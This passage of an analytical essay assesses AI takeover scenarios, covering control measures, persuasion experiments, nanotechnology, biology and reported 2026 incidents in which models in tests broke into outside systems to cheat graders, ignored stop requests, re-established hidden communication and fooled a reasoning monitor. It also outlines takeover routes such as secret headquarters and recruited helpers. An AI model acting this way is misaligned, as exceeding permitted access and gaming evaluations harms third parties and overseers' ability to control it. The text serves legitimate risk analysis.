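A superintelligence might not need to hire anyone or build anything if people gave it what it needed. People have already given some AI systems access without being tricked into it. In a 2025 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, 51 per cent of US government employees used AI every day or several times a week. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan mentions agents that deleted a company's live data, which they could do only because someone had given them permission to delete it.

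Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can hand over work without handing over control. They recommend methods that engineers already use. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system that crosses a set limit. Auditors test a system before anyone relies on it, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because the reviewer either starts approving decisions without checking them or slows the company so much that it loses to a less careful rival.

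Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want control over their AI systems for commercial reasons. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on what AI companies can release and argue for making society more resilient.

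The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AIs are close to human level, because they buy time. Against a superintelligence, it thinks they would be about as useful as a good password against the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. This comparison assumes some of what it needs to prove. The Mossad is formidable because it has agents, money and a state behind it as well as clever planners, and the dispute is about whether an AI could get the equivalent. The group makes a better point when it adds that no intelligence agency relies on computer security alone. Agencies also worry about the loyalty of their own staff, who already have inside access, as many AI systems now do.

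By 2026 Narayanan was defending human control partly as a choice people must make. In September he called the human bottleneck "a good thing", because each point where the process needs a person is a chance to notice a problem. The exception is a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people, which he favours regulating. OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. In his keynote Narayanan argued that people should refuse to let even well-behaved AIs own and run companies, since this would itself be a disaster for human dignity and democracy.

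This is sensible advice, but it makes the delay depend on people's choices. A rule that a person must sign off on each new model lasts only as long as people keep to it, whereas cells take time to divide whatever anyone decides. A company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to drop the rule, as Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about slow reviewers implies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret, and the AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to arms races. Because the armed forces depend on civilian AI, it expects military competition to keep the government from controlling the civilian industry as it should.

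The history of self-driving cars is reassuring mainly about visible failures. Regulators took away Cruise's licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. They would have had no such reason to act against a system that drove perfectly while it waited for more access.

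## Nanotechnology, persuasion and hacking as tests of the charge

An AI that needed factories, loyal helpers and official permission might have to wait years for them. Many takeover scenarios shorten the wait by letting the AI use molecular machines instead of factories, irresistible persuasion instead of loyalty, or hacking instead of permission. Critics who talk of magic usually have one of these abilities in mind, or the ability to create a deadly disease. Each would count as magic if it broke known physics, if it required information or resources that the AI could not have, or if there were no reason to expect that it could be achieved. By the end of 2026 there was direct evidence about persuasion, hacking and biology, but very little about molecular machines.

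### Molecular machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting other molecules in exact positions, much as robot arms place parts on an assembly line. Chemists ordinarily mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler's machines could also build copies of themselves. If each took an hour to make a copy, one machine could become a trillion in 40 hours, given enough energy and raw material.

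The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began work in the early 2000s, describes a molecular factory that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity, cooling and a simple fuel such as propane to make large diamond-like objects with every atom in its intended place.

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought such machines were impossible. He argued in 2001 that they would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, he pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining smaller molecules in a set order. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would not need water,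 because they would bring reactive molecules together mechanically.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such a system might work. A sceptical forum post, *grey goo is unlikely*, mentions the complaint that Smalley refuted a method he had made up himself. It then examines the claimed advantages of such machines over living cells. One of its simpler objections is that machines containing a lot of some rare material would struggle to find enough of it to multiply, much as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

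Yudkowsky made molecular machines part of the case for AI catastrophe. In his best-known scenario, a superintelligence designs them on a computer and gets an ordinary laboratory to make the first crude parts. Each generation of machines builds a better generation, until tiny diamond-like robots have spread everywhere and kill everyone at about the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thinks it would probably find something better.

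titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into how far research on diamond-like machines had actually got. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030. One of its early goals was to lower a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and leave them there. At that scale a tool can't simply let go of what it holds. titotal compares the task to laying a brick by gluing a hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing the hand away. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools left the atoms in place once in five tries and the other never did, though the researchers later reported that a more advanced simulation worked every time.

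Nobody has found out which simulation was right. The only experimental team on the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months. To check whether the atoms had landed, the team needed an image of the surface, and only one group had ever produced one. titotal guesses that at the current rate Drexler's machines are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all.

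Proponents can fairly object that a superintelligence would speed up progress. titotal's discussion of how much AI might help covers only about a decade and assumes no intelligence explosion. But the theorists had published about a dozen papers on the diamond surface before anyone discovered that the experiment was nearly impossible to check. A superintelligence might choose a better material, though it would probably have to learn in a laboratory which one was better.

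The strongest evidence for molecular machines is that life already depends on them. A bacterium can copy itself from simple chemicals, in some species within half an hour, so self-copying machines on this scale break no law of physics. titotal accepts this, and notes that bacteria have the "distinct advantage of actually existing". Researchers have also folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Progress with other materials has been more limited. Chemists have built cars from single molecules, but at top speed these cars would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger.

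Cells are good evidence that machines like cells are possible, but Yudkowsky's scenario requires machines much better than cells. He expects these to be possible because strong chemical bonds hold diamond together, while much weaker forces hold a folded protein in shape. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that cells already operate near the physical limits for tasks such as copying themselves, so evolution has left little room for improvement. But a machine that copied itself no more efficiently than a bacterium could still be tougher or harder for the body to fight, so this argument does not rule out the scenario.

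Molecular machines therefore pass the first condition of the test, at least in some form. The claim that an AI could design superior ones by thought alone and have them working within weeks fails the second condition, because it assumes the results of experiments that nobody has done. It also fails the third, since the existence of bacteria is no reason to expect such speed. A proponent can instead claim that the AI would modify existing bacteria or viruses. This is much more plausible, but anyone who was very confident in the diamond robots should become somewhat less confident when their leading example turns out to be weak.

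### Persuasion and the AI-box games

Some scenarios assume that a superintelligence could persuade people to release it from any confinement. In 2002 Yudkowsky met people who thought developers could safely keep such an AI in a sealed computer and communicate with it only by text. They could not imagine anything it might say that would make them release it. Yudkowsky wanted to test the claim that a superhuman mind could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He offered to play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, with the other person as its gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if he failed.

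According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the games, he won the first two. People who had heard about them then offered him stakes of up to $5,000, and he played three more, winning one and losing two. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, an account by another player, advises against ever playing with a friend.

The games are poor evidence, as Yudkowsky acknowledges when he calls the results "strictly anecdotal". There were only a few, and the players volunteered. Under his rules, neither side may reveal what was said without the other's consent, so nobody else can tell why a gatekeeper gave in. An AI player could win by arguing that a victory for the AI would make the public take the danger seriously, which would be no reason to release a real AI. The rules also remove most of a real guard's defences. The gatekeeper can't consult friends, and if the gatekeeper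 asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.

Still, some people in the games who were sure they would never open the box did open it for a human who was typing to them. This does not show that everyone would, or that anyone would in a job where colleagues were watching.

### What large experiments have found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement out of 100, and the researchers compared those a model had tried to persuade with those who had no such conversation. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. For the best combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect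 of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Many of them could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. The table gives the effects on political opinions in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

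| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. AI still led by 4.1 points. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave about 21p more after talking to AI, and 7p more after talking to a professional fundraiser, than people who had a neutral chat.

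These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since AI now clearly outperforms trained people at persuading by text. But their prediction was about how well AI could get people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to Save the Children is a very mild example of that.

The AI's lead came from writing more and faster. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation instead of 12, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Nothing in the data suggests that it had found an unknown method of persuasion. A faster AI would not gain much from this approach, because people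 can read only so fast.

### Whether persuasion levels off

Nobody has yet found a ceiling, but the returns to larger models are small. Across the models in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the extra effect, in percentage points, was roughly

1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power).

Training a model with ten times as much computing power would therefore add 1.59 points, and using a hundred times as much would add about 3.2. To gain 10 points from size alone, developers would need about two million times as much.

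Models can also become more persuasive without getting larger. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training. Giving models personal information about the people they were talking to, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that human psychology sets a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments could not test these.

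Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with human experts. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, they detected no remaining effect on donations. They don't know whether repeated conversations, such as those people could have with a chatbot they use every day, would sustain the effect.

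Persuasion on this scale falls far short of controlling anyone. A shift of 13 points might change the result of a close referendum, but it would not make an engineer sabotage a power station. The participants were also paid to take part, risked nothing by changing their minds, and heard from nobody arguing the other side.

An AI would not have to persuade everyone, though. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do something seriously wrong. An AI that asked a million people would find a hundred who agreed, but the other 999,900 would refuse, and many of them might report it. A cautious AI would have to work out in advance whom it could safely ask. Human recruiters of spies do this too, and they sometimes succeed and sometimes get arrested. A scenario in which the AI slowly recruits a few willing helpers therefore passes the test, but one in which it can talk anybody into anything fails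 the third condition.

### Breaking into computers

In 2026 four leading developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Before these disclosures, sceptics could argue that an AI in a data centre could not reach the outside world unless someone let it.

The most serious case happened during an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were not supposed to communicate with each other or use the internet, but they found ways to do both and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of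 Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to a tool for detecting intruders.

The models did this to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the models had already found the answer they needed, but believed that the marking program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so they gained no marks from much of the attack. They also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

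After hearing about the case, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by its models, and the company later found a fourth. Someone had mistakenly left the test computers connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out. Their prompts told them that they were in a simulation. The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

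In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. It first had to open an account, and after trying and failing to raise money for a phone number, it found a way to do without one. As sceptics say, an AI with no money or identity papers meets practical obstacles, but some are easy to get round.

In a similar case in May, Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a test, one of them by guessing passwords, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the models reportedly took no information. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which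 it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### From getting in to staying in control

These cases show that existing models, which are not superintelligent, can break into real systems without instructions to attack those particular targets. A takeover scenario can therefore include such a break-in without invoking magic, but anyone proposing one still has to explain how the AI gets into the most important systems, some of which are far better protected than a company with weak passwords.

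Getting into a system is much easier than keeping control of it. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to keep running where its owners could not switch it off, survive when defenders changed passwords and rebuilt machines, and get people to obey it or do without them. None of the incidents shows an AI doing all this. OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. Anthropic found that none of the models in its first three cases had copied itself to another computer. Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that markets and societies adapt to whatever an AI does, so it would face opponents who respond. Hugging Face and OpenAI responded once they knew what was happening.

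OpenAI and Anthropic took a while to find out what had happened. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May. A team at the company noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a security problem in early July had not been told how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system and unknowingly wiped the agents' messages. Within three days the agents had found another way to communicate. The company's monitoring did not trigger the full investigation until 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message. Anthropic did not find its fourth case, which dated from January, until August.

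The models were not trying to keep control, so we cannot conclude that they were unable to. A later assessment by Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued any goal beyond the task. It did find that they were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. The test models were also running without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But another kind of monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

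So the incidents provide little evidence about a determined intruder. Nobody has yet seen a capable model try to stay in a system while defenders who knew about it tried to remove it.

### Biology in the laboratory

The biological attack in *AI 2027* breaks no law of physics, since natural diseases have killed enormous numbers of people, though none has killed everyone. Its practical weakness is that a person or robot would have to do skilled laboratory work, as an AI can supply only instructions.

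Two studies from 2026 suggest how large this gap between knowledge and practice may be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet on difficult, computer-based biology problems. The novices with language models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

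The results were different when novices had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the sequence that was the trial's main measure, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but those differences were also too small to rule out chance.

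This trial is the best direct evidence for the practical-constraints argument in biology, but it has clear limits. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It used models from mid-2025, and later ones may explain laboratory work better. It also tested whether AI can make up for a lack of skill, but an AI with money might hire people who already have the skill, though hiring them would carry the usual risk of discovery.

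### A ranking

From most to least open to the charge of magical thinking, the four abilities come out as follows.

1. **Molecular nanotechnology.** This is the only one of the four that may not be possible in the form the scenarios need. Living cells are a reason to expect some such machines, but nobody has built a self-copying one out of diamond-like material, and the scenarios also assume that an AI could do it fast and with few experiments.
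2. **Persuasion.** AI is already better at it than professionals, at least by text. The charge applies when a scenario turns a temporary shift of a few points into obedience, because there is no evidence that any argument works on everyone.
3. **Biology.** It ranks below persuasion because skilled laboratory workers exist and an AI might be able to hire them, whereas nobody has ever found an irresistible argument. The charge applies if the scenario leaves out the laboratory work or assumes that anyone could do it with good instructions.
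4. **Hacking.** Models have already done it, some of them with techniques that any competent human intruder knows. Only the further claim that an AI could stay in control of what it had entered still needs support.

The abilities that best withstand the charge of magical thinking are ones people already have. Humans hack, recruit helpers and run laboratories, and an AI that did these things somewhat better, in thousands of copies, would not need diamond robots to take over. Proponents can therefore drop the robots without losing the most believable route to a takeover, though they do lose the fastest.

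## Takeover scenarios that need no superhuman feat

Some proponents think a takeover would not require an AI vastly cleverer than everyone else, as the scenarios with diamond robots or irresistible arguments do. AIs about as able as skilled people might win through numbers, or people might put them in charge. If either scenario is realistic, the charge of magical thinking does not apply to it, since ordinary humans have seized power in both ways.

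### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets aside the question of motive. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether the AIs would succeed.

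1. A company trains an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training an AI costs far more than running it, so the company can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there are billions.
4. People use them throughout the economy, perhaps also in robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity.
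5. They acquire at least one "AI headquarters", a property where nobody can switch them off.
6. From there they build, or take control of, enough weapons to defeat everyone else.

None of this requires an ability that people lack. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

The headquarters matters most, because without one, people could shut down the servers. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people through threats, deception or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover, and have these allies rent the property. Or the AIs could stay on their owner's servers and pretend to do useful work. He adds that a large population of AIs might fit into a small space, possibly underground.

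Electricity makes the underground version difficult. Karnofsky assumes that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs perhaps four times that many in practice, so a million copies would need about 250,000 chips. With cooling, these would draw some 350 megawatts, as much as nearly 300,000 American homes. Newer chips need less, but the power use and heat would still be hard to hide in a bunker. A headquarters that looked like an ordinary data centre would avoid the problem, because ordinary data centres also use a lot of electricity.

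### Counting the copies again

Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would require. He assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train the AI and 10¹⁴ a second to run it. The calculations used in training would therefore be enough to run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to a workforce more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces working for a year.

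An estimate based on how developers train language models gives a much smaller number. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 2N calculations to generate one token. Training on one token takes about 6N, because adjusting the parameters takes roughly twice as many calculations as making the prediction. So the computing power used to train a model on D tokens can later generate about 3D tokens.

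Suppose that D is 15 trillion, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The same computing power can then generate 45 trillion tokens. Suppose also that a copy does one person's work by generating 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year. It needs

10 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 72 million tokens a year,

and 45 trillion divided by 72 million is 625,000 worker-years.

Model size cancels out of this calculation, so it can't explain the difference from Karnofsky's figure. Working hours can't explain it either. Karnofsky's copies never rest, so counting their work in 2,000-hour years would widen the gap, raising his total to about 1.4 billion, or about 2,200 times 625,000.

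The difference comes from the amount of computation used in training. At 10 tokens a second, an AI that needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second would have about 5 trillion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and Karnofsky assumed 2,200 times as many. He expected training human-level AI to take a very large amount of computation compared with running it. If training takes less, human-level AI could arrive sooner, but its developer would have far fewer copies at the start.

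The new figure is also rough. A copy that has to think at length before each action would need more tokens to do the same work. But the chips are still available after training ends, and if the training run took three months, they could do the work of 2.5 million people year-round.

An organisation of 2.5 million skilled workers would be formidable, but the world has about 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky argues that a hostile population of AIs "in the same ballpark" as humanity would be a problem for all of civilisation. Reaching that size from 2.5 million would take about eleven doublings, and each would require more chips and electricity or more efficient software. So the argument from numbers depends heavily on growth. People would see much of this growth, but they would also be funding it if the AIs were profitable.

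### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs grow in number and people give them authority. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival by two months.

- **October 2027.** Safety researchers at OpenBrain have circumstantial evidence that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.
- **November 2027.** Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to people.
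- **December 2027.** Senior officials talk to the successor, Agent-5, for hours every day and come to rely on its advice.
- **2028.** Agent-5 helps to run the economy and the armed forces, and directs people as they build factories in special economic zones. By the end of the year these produce a million robots a month.
- **2029.** The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty under which a single new AI replaces both. People think it will serve both countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it.
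- **2030.** Robot factories need the land where people live, and the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The human behaviour in "AI 2027" is its most realistic part. Everyone who gives Agent-5 more authority has an ordinary reason, such as fear of China, Agent-5's good results or the wish to keep a useful adviser. "AI 2027" deliberately leaves out mind control, and says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup in 2027, but it waits because people might still shut it down.

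The timetable for robots is harder to accept. Factories worldwide installed roughly 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. In AI 2027, the special zones reach a million a month within a year, which is about 22 times that rate and a much steeper rise than American aircraft factories managed in the Second World War. Agent-5 converts existing factories, which would help, and the scenario includes some delays, such as slow regulatory approval of new medicines. But AI 2027 doesn't explain how the AI could be confident that a dozen biological weapons would infect nearly everyone unnoticed and then kill on command, when it could never have tested them on such a scale.

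The takeover doesn't depend on these weapons. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of keeping control, more than two years before the killing. The authors' summary also emphasises that people voluntarily hand over autonomy while everything seems to be going well. One of the authors told Lawfare that the AIs' real goals become apparent only once they are in charge of everything.

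In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true but gives readers specific claims to examine. The exact sequence in *AI 2027* is therefore very unlikely, and an implausible step counts strongly against its takeover scenario only if the takeover needs that step and nothing else could replace it.

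### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book has to work without official permission. A company runs its new system, Sable, overnight on an enormous number of chips to see whether it can solve famous problems in mathematics. Sable forms a plan that night and later gets a copy of itself out of the company's control. It acquires money online and finds people who will work for it. With their help, it releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to design treatments and need robots to replace lost workers, so they give AI more and more computing power. Sable eventually makes itself far more intelligent and uses molecular machines to remake the planet.

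People already steal money and hire helpers, and the hacking incidents of 2026 make an escape easier to believe. The virus is less plausible, because even skilled laboratory workers would struggle to produce such a complicated effect without many experiments. But the virus doesn't have to kill everyone, only to make people need what the AI can offer. The molecular machines raise all the doubts about nanotechnology, but they appear only after Sable has already won.

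### Losing control without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control without any AI planning to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences.

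AI could weaken each of these ties as it became cheaper or better than people. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. The effects could also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept the changes. Eventually people might be unable to reverse them, even if most wanted to.

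In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the paper's authors contrasts this process with the sudden takeovers in *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The author thinks humanity could lose all power by one path or the other, and that this may be more likely than not.

The process can take as long as it needs to, and each step pays for itself, so it fits well within the practical constraints. Its weak point is politics, because people can keep power after the economy stops needing their labour. Most pensioners no longer work, for example, yet they have a great deal of influence in democracies. But the soldiers, judges and officials in those democracies are human, and in this scenario they might not be.

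Gradual disempowerment is also a borderline case of takeover. People may agree to every step and still not want the result. If they want to reverse it but can't, AI systems control humanity's future against its will, whether or not any system tried to take control.

The table marks how each scenario handles the practical constraints.

| Scenario | Data and experiments | Materials and energy | Time | Human cooperation |
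|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's copies | Respects, until the AIs need new weapons | Strains | Respects, as it sets no deadline | Strains, as the AIs need secret allies |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Strains | Strains | Strains | Respects |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Strains, and ignores at the end | Respects, but ignores at the end | Strains | Respects |
| Gradual disempowerment | Respects | Respects | Respects | Strains, as people must fail to change course |

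### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

None of these scenarios has happened, so proponents look for precedents in which a small force defeated a much larger one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a tiny country with no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East.

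Kokotajlo argued against the idea that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. He says in the post that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that he had since read more history and hadn't changed his mind.

The cases do refute the simple idea about power, but "small force" is misleading. Local allies made up the great majority of Cortés's army. Peoples who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, supplied tens of thousands of fighters for their own reasons. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, treats the empire's fall as a case study in hegemony and defection, and warns that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war. Afonso also had help from local forces and reinforcements from Portugal.

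Disease also contributed greatly to the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, which Kokotajlo wrote before reading the histories, he predicted that disease helped Pizarro mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war. Even on this account, disease gave Pizarro a divided enemy. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, since Europeans brought no comparable epidemic to Asia. But Afonso's conquests were also the most limited, as he took ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo's post describes Afonso's plan as complete by 1513, though his attack on Aden failed that year and he secured Hormuz only in 1515.

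Choosing three winners also exaggerates the odds of success. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them got back to Spanish territory. He had much the same weapons as Cortés but found no powerful allies.

So the best lesson for AI is that an attacker can exploit divisions among the defenders. An AI would not have to fight humanity if it could help some people against others, as it does in *AI 2027*. The people it helped might think they were using it, as the Tlaxcalans thought they were using the Spaniards. People today do have more warning than the Inca emperor, who had apparently never heard what happened to the Aztecs, because governments have been reading about AI takeover for years.

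### Whether the copies would stick together

Conquerors have to cooperate with each other too, and Karnofsky assumes that AIs would. He mentions that they could email each other, but being able to communicate wouldn't make them loyal. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that AIs would unite against people. In a 2009 blog post, he compared living among superhuman robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer and needs the locals to obey the law, but doesn't need them to share his or her values. AIs that traded with each other would want secure property and contracts, and robbing humans might weaken the rules that protected the AIs themselves.

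This objection is about motive. Hanson's AIs could have the power to act together and still choose not to. The conquests are a reason to doubt the objection, since European settlers respected each other's property for centuries while taking land from the people who already lived there.

Cooperation also affects power, because one informer can ruin a plot. If each of n copies independently has a probability p of warning people, the chance that nobody does is

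(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the plot, it would stay secret about 37 per cent of the time. With 625,000 copies, it would almost certainly come out. But copies of one model would not decide independently. If one is willing to stay silent, most of the others probably are too. The early evidence is mixed, since the models that broke into Hugging Face cooperated imperfectly.

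### How people and other AIs might respond

In *My response to AI 2027*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) criticises *AI 2027* for giving only one side extraordinary abilities. He concludes that if the defenders had them too, the scenario's biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. He wants individuals to run their own AIs that are explicitly loyal to them. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario's race ending, nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal.

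Buterin's objection is about power, but its strength depends on the motives of the defenders' AIs. If people can trust those AIs, an attacking AI loses much of its advantage. If the defenders' AIs would rather make a deal with the attacker, having more of them makes things worse. Karnofsky similarly says that a balance of power between companies or countries is little help if AIs everywhere side with each other. The AI Futures Project does take rivalry seriously, and its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a race between four leading AI projects.

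People might also see a takeover coming. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but points out that civil wars and revolutions can break out quickly once enough people see a chance of winning. But governments can practise for such a crisis. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a series of exercises at the research organisation RAND about a "robot insurgency".

Pinker quotes the last days of humanity in *AI 2027* under the heading "Really? Really?". When its authors published the scenario in April 2025, they named 2027 as the single most likely year, and Pinker pointed out in November 2026 that this was about six weeks away. He acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. A missed date would count against them as forecasters, but the power claim doesn't include a date. They have not given up on 2027 either. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of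 doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that their November update expects an AI that can match an AI company's researchers at some point that year.

A better objection is Pinker's point that AIs depend on people for chips and electricity. In Robbins's summary, Alexander replies that people will hand over the power, and in *AI 2027*, long before 2030, people have lost any real chance of switching the AIs off.

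Scenarios in which AIs plot to take control also assume that the AIs want power. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. If it doesn't, the AIs in these scenarios lack a motive, however strong they are. Gradual disempowerment would still be possible, because it doesn't require any AI to want power.

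### How hard extinction would be

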